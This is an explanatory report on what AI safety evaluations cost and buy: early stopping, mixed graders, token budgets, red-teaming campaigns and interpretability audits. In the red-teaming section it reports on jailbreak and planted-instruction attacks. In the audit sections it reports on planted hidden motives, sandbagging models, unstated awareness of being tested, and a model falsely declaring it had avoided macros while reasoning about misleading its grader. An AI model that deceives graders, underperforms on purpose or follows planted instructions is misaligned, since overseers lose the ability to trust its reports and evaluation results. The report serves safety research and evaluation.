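The savings shrink to between 2-fold and 3.5-fold when the tasks are for agents, according to Hugging Face. An exam has thousands of short questions, many nearly redundant, whereas an agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks. Each task is a long sequence of actions that can go wrong in its own way, and the evaluator has to pay for the whole sequence to learn whether it succeeded. Savings of that size would cut the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 bill to between $11,000 and $20,000. Hugging Face found no general method of compressing benchmarks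 in which the agent trains new models. One pass through MLE-Bench, for example, takes 1,800 hours of processor time, and leaving out some of its competitions changes what it measures.

The savings on agent benchmarks come from keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. This works for ranking models, since tasks that every model passes or fails don't help to rank them. But it is a poor rule for safety evaluators who want to know when a model first becomes able to do something dangerous, because it excludes every task that no model has yet solved. A 100-question exam can also preserve a ranking, but finding no failures in 100 questions gives far less evidence about rare failures than finding none in 14,000. Item response theory also needs a bank of answers from earlier models, which a new safety test may not have.

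### Stopping early

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free tool, optstop, that needs no such bank. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance, so they keep testing questions whose results are already clear and may have no attempts left for the uncertain ones. With optstop, they set the precision they need and stop when they reach it.

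The tool tracks a credible interval, the range that should contain the model's true score with a chosen probability. In the institute's test the probability was 97%, and sampling stopped once the interval was narrower than five percentage points. The tool can also stop sampling if the interval is barely shrinking. The same rules apply to repeated attempts at one question and to a whole group of questions.

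*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings. In each, a model attempted about 200 questions ten times, and the paper compared the score from all 2,000 or so attempts with the score at the point where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. The two scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. Savings were largest for scores on a continuous scale, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail. On pass-or-fail benchmarks, the average saving was 73%.

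Large savings were easier because the plan allowed a generous number of attempts, ten at every question. The test also used ordinary exams and writing tasks rather than agents. An evaluator who can run only two attempts at each task has few to cut, though the institute points out that stopping even a few long runs can save a lot.

Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. Suppose an evaluator has no prior view of a model's success rate, and the rate is the same for every attempt. After about 80 failures in a row, the 97% interval for that rate is less than five percentage points wide, so the evaluator could stop. But a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 44% chance of failing 80 times in a row. If the task were to build a working cyberattack, the evaluator would quite likely have stopped before seeing the model succeed.

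Optstop has a safeguard against this. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times as wide as it is. In the simplified example, the evaluator would then need about 415 failures before stopping, and the chance of missing the one-in-100 model would fall to 1.5%. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would still go unnoticed 66% of the time. The nine-setting test never triggered the safeguard, since even the worst model in it succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch validated the safeguard in a separate analysis. For dangerous abilities, the evaluator should base the precision target on the lowest success rate that matters, because a margin of a few percentage points is adequate for comparing two models but far too loose for detecting rare successes.

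### Mixing cheap graders with expensive ones

Evaluators can also save money on grading. A small model can grade thousands of answers cheaply but makes mistakes, while experts are more accurate and much more expensive. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, shows how to divide a budget between the two.

The cheap grader scores every answer and the expensive one scores a random share of them. The differences between their grades show how far off the cheap grader is on average, and the evaluator corrects the overall score accordingly. This removes the cheap grader's bias however bad it is, although a worse grader leaves more random error. The best share to send to the expensive grader is

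share = √[(c/C) × E / (V − E)]

where c and C are the prices of a cheap and an expensive grade, E is the average squared difference between the two graders, and V is the variance of the expensive grader's scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful, the cheap grader is wrong about 10% of them, and an expert costs 100 times as much. Then V is 0.25, E is 0.1, and experts should check about 8% of the answers. The evaluator gets the same precision as from experts alone for half the money.

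The method can do better when some answers are much harder to grade than others, because it can send answers to the expensive grader more often when the cheap one is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of head-to-head comparisons between models' answers, using AI models as both graders. They needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 with a typical error of five percentage points. On a version restricted to the easiest and hardest cases, they needed about 50%. The method also improved accuracy estimates on a question-answering dataset with human grades. There, choosing which answers to check helped little more than checking at random, because the cheap grader's estimated uncertainty varied little between answers.

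Rare harms are again the difficult case. If 1% of answers are harmful, V is only about 0.01. A cheap grader that is wrong about 2% of answers has an E of 0.02, while a grader that called every answer harmless would be wrong about only 1%. The cheap grader is therefore useless for random checking, and under the formula the experts grade every answer. Selective checking could recover part of the saving if most of the cheap grader's errors were false alarms. The experts could check every flagged answer and a small sample of the others, but that sample would have to be large enough to catch harmful answers the cheap grader had missed.

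The saving also depends on how much of the total cost is grading. On PaperBench, halving the $1,320 grading cost would cut the total by only 7%. The saving might be a good deal larger on METR's new judgment tasks, where staff read the answers, if a model could learn to imitate their grades.

### Small budgets understate what a model can do

All of these methods reduce the number of attempts or the cost of grading them. Cutting attempts short also saves money, but it is riskier. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests in which the institute gave agents increasingly large token budgets for the same tasks. Around 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least ten million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. No model finished a longer simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

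The token limit has a large effect on estimated time horizons. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time. It was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. An evaluator who kept the old limit would underestimate both the current model's ability and the speed of progress.

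A fixed token limit distorts results most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. So a limit that is generous for most of a benchmark may cut the agent off on the tasks that would reveal a new ability. Extra tokens didn't help on a health benchmark, where every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

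Claude Opus 4.1 charges $15 per million tokens that it reads. At that price, raising the budget for each task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raises the maximum cost per task from $37.50 to $750, before any discount for text the model reads repeatedly. AISI used 78 of its own cyber tasks in one comparison, and running each of them once would cost at most about $2,900 with the smaller budget and $58,500 with the larger. Stopping early can offset only part of this increase. Optstop's average saving of 73% on pass-or-fail benchmarks would fund budgets 3.7 times as large, but the larger budget here is 20 times the smaller one. It is cheaper to start with the small budget and give the large one only to tasks the model has failed.

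A precise score at a small budget can't replace a score at a larger one. Repeated attempts at 2.5 million tokens can show that a model almost never succeeds within that limit, but not what it would do with 50 million. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower limit on the model's ability. AISI therefore recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets. It is also trying to define the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks, and to predict expensive results from cheap runs, which would remove much of the conflict between cost and accuracy.

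Until that works, evaluators who report that a model can't do something should also report the budget they tested with. A serious criminal may already be able to afford an attack that needs $750 of computing. If prices fall as fast as Cottier estimates, the same attack would cost between less than a dollar and about $83 a year later. At most of the rates in that range, it would cost less than $37.50 within the year. An evaluator who had stopped testing at $37.50 because few attackers would spend more would then be wrong.

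## Red teaming: what a search for failures buys

Unlike a benchmark, which runs a known number of attempts at known tasks, red teaming is a search, and nobody knows in advance how many failures it will find for a given budget. Experts, members of the public and other AI models can all search, at very different prices.

### Experts, crowds and machines

UK AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that each get a model to comply with a range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes of expert time on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.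 Searches this short fit into even a three-day testing window. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for skilled contractors, seven hours would cost $700, not counting the two years the team had already spent learning to do this work.

Public competitions get far more attempts, from people who mostly work for the chance of a prize. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that AISI sponsored with several developers on a platform run by the company Gray Swan. It covered 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as an agent that handles medical records. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a second Gray Swan competition, held later in 2025. Participants tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails, while keeping the agent's reply from revealing the attack.

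Developers also run their own campaigns. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two attempts to get past the company's filters around its Claude model, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a later test of improved filters.

| Campaign | Searchers | Duration | Effort | Prizes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent competition, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 30 days | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | Over 62,000 successes |
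| Planted-instruction competition, late 2025 | 464 | 3 weeks | 272,000 attempts | $40,000 | 8,648 successes |
| Anthropic's first bounty | 183 | 2 months | Over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 offered | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 339 | 7 days | 3,700 hours | $55,000 | 4 people passed every level, 1 with a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's improved filters | Not given | Not given | 1,700 hours | Not given | 1 high-risk vulnerability |

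Both Gray Swan competitions offered about $86 in prizes per participant. Anthropic's demo paid about $15 per hour of effort, far less than experts would charge, because participants who found nothing worked for free. A sponsor also has to pay for designing scenarios, running the models and judging disputed results, so the full cost is higher than the prize money.

Non-experts contribute most of the hours in a crowdsourced search. In Anthropic's demo, all 339 participants passed the first of eight levels and four passed the last. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. A sponsor who doesn't know in advance who the best searchers are can use a competition to find them.

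In an automated search, one AI model attacks another, sees how it responds and tries again. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to do this. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. They give no price, but the fixed cost was clearly very high. Once trained, GPT-Red can attack a new model as soon as it has access. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper approach from Google DeepMind, which uses existing models as attackers. Sixteen agents share notes, with up to 320 attempts at each scenario.

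Auditing agents look for unwanted tendencies in the same way. In Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, one model holds long conversations with the model under test, another scores the transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones. Running more conversations is cheap, so researchers' reading time is likely to limit how many an audit can use.

### What one failure costs

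The first Gray Swan competition paid $2.77 in prizes per successful attack, and the second paid $4.63. These figures understate the price of finding a distinct failure, because many successful attacks repeat the same one. UK AISI says the first competition identified 62,000 vulnerabilities, but there were only 968 combinations of model and scenario to break. Participants broke all of them, at about $177 in prizes per combination.

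In the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues saved up to nine successful attacks for each combination that anyone had broken. The resulting 2,679 attacks averaged seven per combination, so participants must have broken about 380 combinations. Many of those breaks had a common cause. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers also sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, so failures can be counted by attack, combination or strategy.

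| What counts as one failure | Number | Prize money per failure |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | 8,648 | $4.63 |
| A model that fails in a given scenario | About 380 | About $105 |
| An attack strategy | 27 | About $1,500 |

The strategy count only roughly approximates the number of underlying weaknesses. Still, the price varies by a factor of more than 300 depending on the unit counted, so anyone who advertises a low cost per vulnerability should say what they counted. A developer who wants to know how many repairs to make needs a figure closer to the one in the last row.

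The cost of a successful attack also depends on how robust the model is. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt accounts for an equal share of the prizes, a success cost about $29 against Opus and $1.70 against Gemini. Universal jailbreaks of well-defended systems cost even more. Anthropic's demo paid $55,000 and found one universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, the participants' time would have been worth another $370,000.

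Bounty rules also determine which failures a sponsor pays for. In the public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This rule screens out flukes and makes reports easier to confirm. But an attack that works 10% of the time earns nothing, even though someone who sent it to 1,000 agents could expect to hijack 100.

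### Why the last failures cost the most

A search tends to find common failures first. Suppose a model has ten failures that a searcher finds after 10 hours on average, and ten that each take 1,000 hours on average. If failure i turns up at a constant rate λᵢ per hour, then

expected distinct failures after T hours = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢT))

After 50 hours, the searcher should have found 9.9 of the common failures and 0.5 of the rare ones. At $100 an hour, that is $480 per failure. Another 50 hours should add only about 0.5 failures, almost all of them rare, at $9,400 per failure.

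The number of successful attacks can hide this decline. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, because participants could reuse attacks that worked. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario included in the results, and after that, further successes against it could not add a new scenario. An organiser deciding when to stop should therefore track new kinds of failure rather than total successes.

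Returns can also increase for a while if the searcher is learning. Kurakin and colleagues set their strongest attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, against a copy of itself in 100 scenarios. It broke 13 of them within 150 attempts each and 21 more within the full 320. That works out at 1,000 to 1,150 attempts per failure in the first stage and 530 to 700 in the second, depending on how early it broke each scenario. Sharing lessons between scenarios helped even more. When Argon attacked an older model without any saved strategies, 35% of scenarios remained unbroken after 150 attempts, compared with only 5% when it could save what worked and use it in later scenarios. A red team that finds nothing on its first day might therefore stop just as its search is becoming productive.

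Counting very rare failures is expensive. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,700 hours, which would cost $170,000 at $100 an hour. If each hour had the same chance of success, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in about 300 hours to one in 67,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in those 1,700 hours or in the first bounty's 3,000 hours, so the results on universal jailbreaks alone don't show that the improved filters are stronger. Anthropic has better evidence from less serious failures, which are common enough to compare. For example, one of its changes cut successful attempts by more than half.

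### Effort as a measure of robustness

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Every system would therefore get the same score if AISI recorded only success or failure, so it also records how long the search took. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's improved filters, similarly uses the rate at which red teamers discover vulnerabilities and the shortest time to a discovery. These measures matter in practice because a longer search will deter more attackers.

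The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is 42-fold, but it comes from one search of each system. If search times vary at random, with the same chance of success in every minute, two equally robust systems would show a gap this large in favour of the second about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real. Further evidence is that the second system required a new attack, whereas a publicly known one was enough for the first.

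Davies (2025), who leads the AISI team that uses search time, calls it "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. A single figure would hide these differences. Davies also says that the team's methods become more sophisticated as defences improve. If this year's model and next year's both take seven hours, the defences may have improved as much as the attackers did.

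### When a search finds nothing

Reproducing a failure proves that the failure is possible, but a search may find nothing because the searcher is weak. Kurakin and colleagues show how much the searcher's strength can matter by giving four attackers the same 150 attempts at each scenario.

| Attacker | Scenarios where Gemini 3.6 Flash held out | Scenarios where Gemini 4 Argon held out |
|---|---|---|
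| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3% | 87% |

To show that a search is strong enough, a positive control has to be about as hard to break as the model under test. An evaluator who used any of the three Flash models as the attacker could have reported that Argon resisted every attack. The same attackers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in at least 83% of scenarios, but that model would have been too easy to break to serve as the control.

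The scenarios do not show how much harm Argon would do in practice. The attacker's goal was an irrelevant and usually harmless action, and a model that follows a planted instruction to log somebody's heart rate might still refuse to steal a password. Google had also switched off the defences outside the model.

Human searches can also miss many failures. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a replica of the second Gray Swan competition, while people had succeeded in 13%. The comparison is uneven because the human competitors spread their attempts over 13 models. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. A developer who can afford both would benefit from using people to look for new kinds of failure and software to measure how widely each kind occurs.

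### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates from different campaigns often doesn't support the conclusions people draw. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. They give the example of a medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding patients wouldn't fix.

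The second Gray Swan competition produced three failure rates for Claude Opus 4.5. The model failed in 0.5% of all attempts, which is the rate for a typical attempt by a mixed crowd. It failed in 2.5% of replays of attacks that had beaten at least one model, which measures its resistance to known attacks. It failed in 35% of scenarios, which measures how many kinds of task somebody could eventually subvert. Comparing Opus's per-attempt rate with another model's per-scenario rate would make Opus look far safer than it is.

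Two rates can also match by coincidence. Attempts succeeded 3.4% of the time in the first competition and 3.2% in the second, which might suggest that models had hardly improved in between. But the second competition had different models and scenarios, and most of its scenarios required attackers to hide what they had done. (The paper on the first competition gives an average rate of 12.7%, because it counts user sessions instead of attempts.)

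The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the prompts from one large study of jailbreaks, which had reported success rates above 80% for political requests to two OpenAI models. They judged that only one of the ten political prompts clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers most of these prompts may be doing what its developer intended.

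They don't conclude that every red team should produce better statistics. Some searches are existence proofs, in that they show a failure can happen or they reveal a problem nobody had thought of. A developer can repair such a failure without knowing how often it occurs. The result misleads only when somebody turns it into a rate and compares that rate with another.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether a user could act on it or could have found the same thing with a search engine. They add that many campaigns publish only a terse summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks on biological safeguards, but publishing the number of people, hours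 and failures would reveal little to an attacker and would let outsiders judge how thorough the search was.

### How long a failure stays useful

Once a developer knows about an attack, it can train the next model to resist it. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the late-2025 competition on GPT-5.6, released the following year, none worked, but a new search by GPT-Red in the same scenarios still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. Google's newest models follow the same pattern. Kurakin and colleagues report that replayed competition attacks succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, yet their own search broke Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios. A saved set of attacks can therefore become saturated as a benchmark within a year, even though models are still vulnerable to new attacks.

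Classes of attack last longer than individual attacks. OpenAI reports that one class discovered by GPT-Red succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1. OpenAI knew about the class and trained against it, and the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. Weaknesses also carry over to models that nobody attacked directly. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 16% worked. The figure for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 45%.

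The attacks that cost the most to find may also be the most reusable. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. A successful attack on a robust model cost $29 instead of $1.70, but it could still be better value for someone who wants to test many models, though 44 attacks are a small sample.

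An automated attacker also goes out of date if developers train models against it. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction. But OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure partly reflects how well it learned to resist that particular attacker. Wallace and colleagues also kept some of GPT-Red's strongest planted-instruction attacks, and whole categories of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in those tests, though scoring errors made a perfect result impossible.

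Evaluators have responded by repeating the search. OpenAI describes AISI's work on its biological safeguards as a continuing collaboration rather than a test before each launch. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the planted-instruction competition between late 2025 and August 2026, including one in each of June, July and August. If every round offered the original $40,000 in prizes, the total would be $240,000, less than a tenth of the cost of building LAB-Bench.

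## Interpretability audits: what looking inside a model adds

A red team can find a failure only if some prompt triggers it. An interpretability audit examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text, and so might also find a failure that the model hides during testing. Auditors nearly always talk to the model as well, and some can search its training data, so measuring what internal tools add requires comparing what auditors find with them to what they would have found without them.

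### The tools and what they cost

A probe is a small classifier. It multiplies each number in a list h of the model's activations by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b to give a score, w · h + b. Auditors set the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. A trained probe takes very little computation, so auditors can run it on everything a model writes. But they have to know what they are looking for and have examples of it.

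A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features without needing labels. It represents each list of activations as a sum of a few of those features. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature means from the passages that activate it most strongly.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Auditors run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one honest and one dishonest, and take the difference between the activations. They then add that difference to the model's activations while it is answering and see what changes.

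The newest tools turn activations into text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, retrained copies of models to answer plain questions about activations. Training took 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90, on a newer processor, for one with 70 billion. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders go without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, measured by

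fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

For Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, raising this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 to $5 per processor-hour, the autoencoder would cost $1,150 to $2,900 and the larger oracle $180 to $450, excluding staff time, failed attempts and preparing the training data. Frontier models would cost far more, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the expense could be prohibitive.

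| Tool | What a new model needs | What auditors can reuse | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A newly trained classifier | Labelled examples | Reading activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | A new dictionary, with each feature interpreted | Training text | Reading activations |
| Steering | New difference vectors | Pairs of prompts | Changing activations |
| Activation oracle | A retrained copy of the model | Training questions | Activations and a trainable copy |
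| Natural language autoencoder | Two retrained copies | Training text | Activations and trainable copies |

"New" here means a new base model. Karvonen and colleagues used each oracle on fine-tuned versions of its base model without retraining the oracle. Anthropic usually trains its autoencoders on an early version of a Claude model. They appear to work on later versions, though Anthropic's researchers have not studied this carefully. If the autoencoders do work on later versions, auditors can have them ready before the final model exists.

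The autoencoder's text descriptions are easy to read but expensive to produce. Each one is about 500 tokens long, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, or $125 at an assumed $25 per million. Auditors therefore describe only a sample of the activations. The descriptions also contain fabrications, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text.

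*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a subtler problem with oracles. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. The answer may then be correct but add nothing to what the auditor would learn from reading the transcript.

### Planted flaws

To test auditing methods, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the flaw was a hidden motive. Anthropic trained a model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 mistakes supposedly made by the software that scores models' answers in training. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. For instance, the model put chocolate in recipes because the study said the software gave such recipes higher scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and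 colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the motive.

Access to the training data was crucial to that result, so it is weaker evidence for looking inside models than it seems. In a later version with AI agents as auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training text included the planted documents, so it may have been little more than a complicated way to search for them.

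Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without any training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other internal tools. An auditor would need seven or eight runs per success instead of more than 33. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they often found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. It helped again when agents had all the training data, because they spent their time searching the later stages, which didn't contain the documents. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

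Testing a tool on one planted motive gives limited evidence of how well it works. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russian interests, and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or demonstrations of it, and trained the models either weakly or strongly not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run, it wrote 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. The budget was the same every time, so differences in success show how much a tool helps for a given amount of work by the agent.

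With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the flawed model continued as plain text rather than as an assistant answering a user. Tools that did examine the internals helped with the easiest models and slightly reduced success with the hardest.

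| How the researchers planted the flaw | Training against confession | Average effect of five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Some tools worked better on particular models than they did on average. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent detected this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two conversational tools. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

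Extra tools can do harm because finding evidence is only part of an audit. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer. The agent went on asking general questions about puzzles. A better agent might have followed up the clue, so these results may understate what internal tools could do for a skilled person or a stronger model. (The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.)

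Human auditors did badly in one run of a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and two were. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting and probing, they classified one model correctly. They suspected all three models that were not underperforming and declared only Cedar, which was underperforming, fit for deployment. At $100 an hour, the work would have cost $16,000.

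The probes correctly detected signs of deception in the model Cedar across many tasks where the auditors had found none by reading its answers. But the probes also reacted to harmless quirks of style in other models. The auditors had no good way to tell these quirks from deception, so they gave the probe results little weight.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore full performance in both underperforming models, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on the second and finished with two of five correct. Training sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, so the method is better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Removing it is often enough for a developer who wants to know what a model can do. In this audit, permission to train the models was more useful than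 the ability to read their activations.

### Audits before real releases

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Auditors of a real model have no planted answer to check against, so the best evidence that the tool helped comes from cases where they confirmed its output by another method.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly included the user's supposed native language, long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated only the question into English. The developer then knew what to fix, which it could not have learned from talking to the model alone.

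In another case, the tool made a failure look less sinister. The auditors gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum that comes to 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum in advance and relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the next word, supported this explanation. References to deception appeared only when the model misreported the calculator's result, which the auditors took as a sign that it had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive.

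The same tool gave more worrying results for Mythos Preview. When the model was told to write a script without macros, it used one anyway and added a variable declaring that it hadn't. The tool's descriptions contained reasoning about misleading the grader, but nothing like it appeared in the model's written output.

The audits also looked for unstated awareness of being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and in seven of those evaluations the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on a standard set of programming problems, 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and less than 1% in users' real conversations.

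These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test. On a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the 50 tokens usually missed the passage where the model expressed it. Still, the rate fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from recognising tests. Auditors can also use steering to reduce the model's awareness, rerun a test and check whether the model still behaves well. Anthropic did this with nine alignment tests during the Opus 4.6 audit.

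Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't give the staff time or cost of either audit. The computing for the awareness check was probably cheap. With 50 transcripts from each of 16 evaluations, the descriptions would come to 20 million tokens, or about $500 at $25 per million. Staff time costs more, and developers usually have only days or a few weeks before deployment, so a plausible range is two people for one week to five people for three weeks. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, that is $8,000 to $60,000, not counting the years of research that produced the tools.

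### Reading neurons directly

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because a network's neurons seemed unintelligible. One neuron might respond to several unrelated things. If that impression was mostly mistaken, auditors could read the neurons as soon as the model exists, without first training a sparse autoencoder.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons are largely interpretable when their positive and negative activations are treated separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of these halves had one main function and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on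 what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of the network they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

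Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. But other researchers had been moving towards the same conclusion. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. In work for Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

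An auditor of a larger model would have more neurons to examine, however clean each one was. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token grew about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

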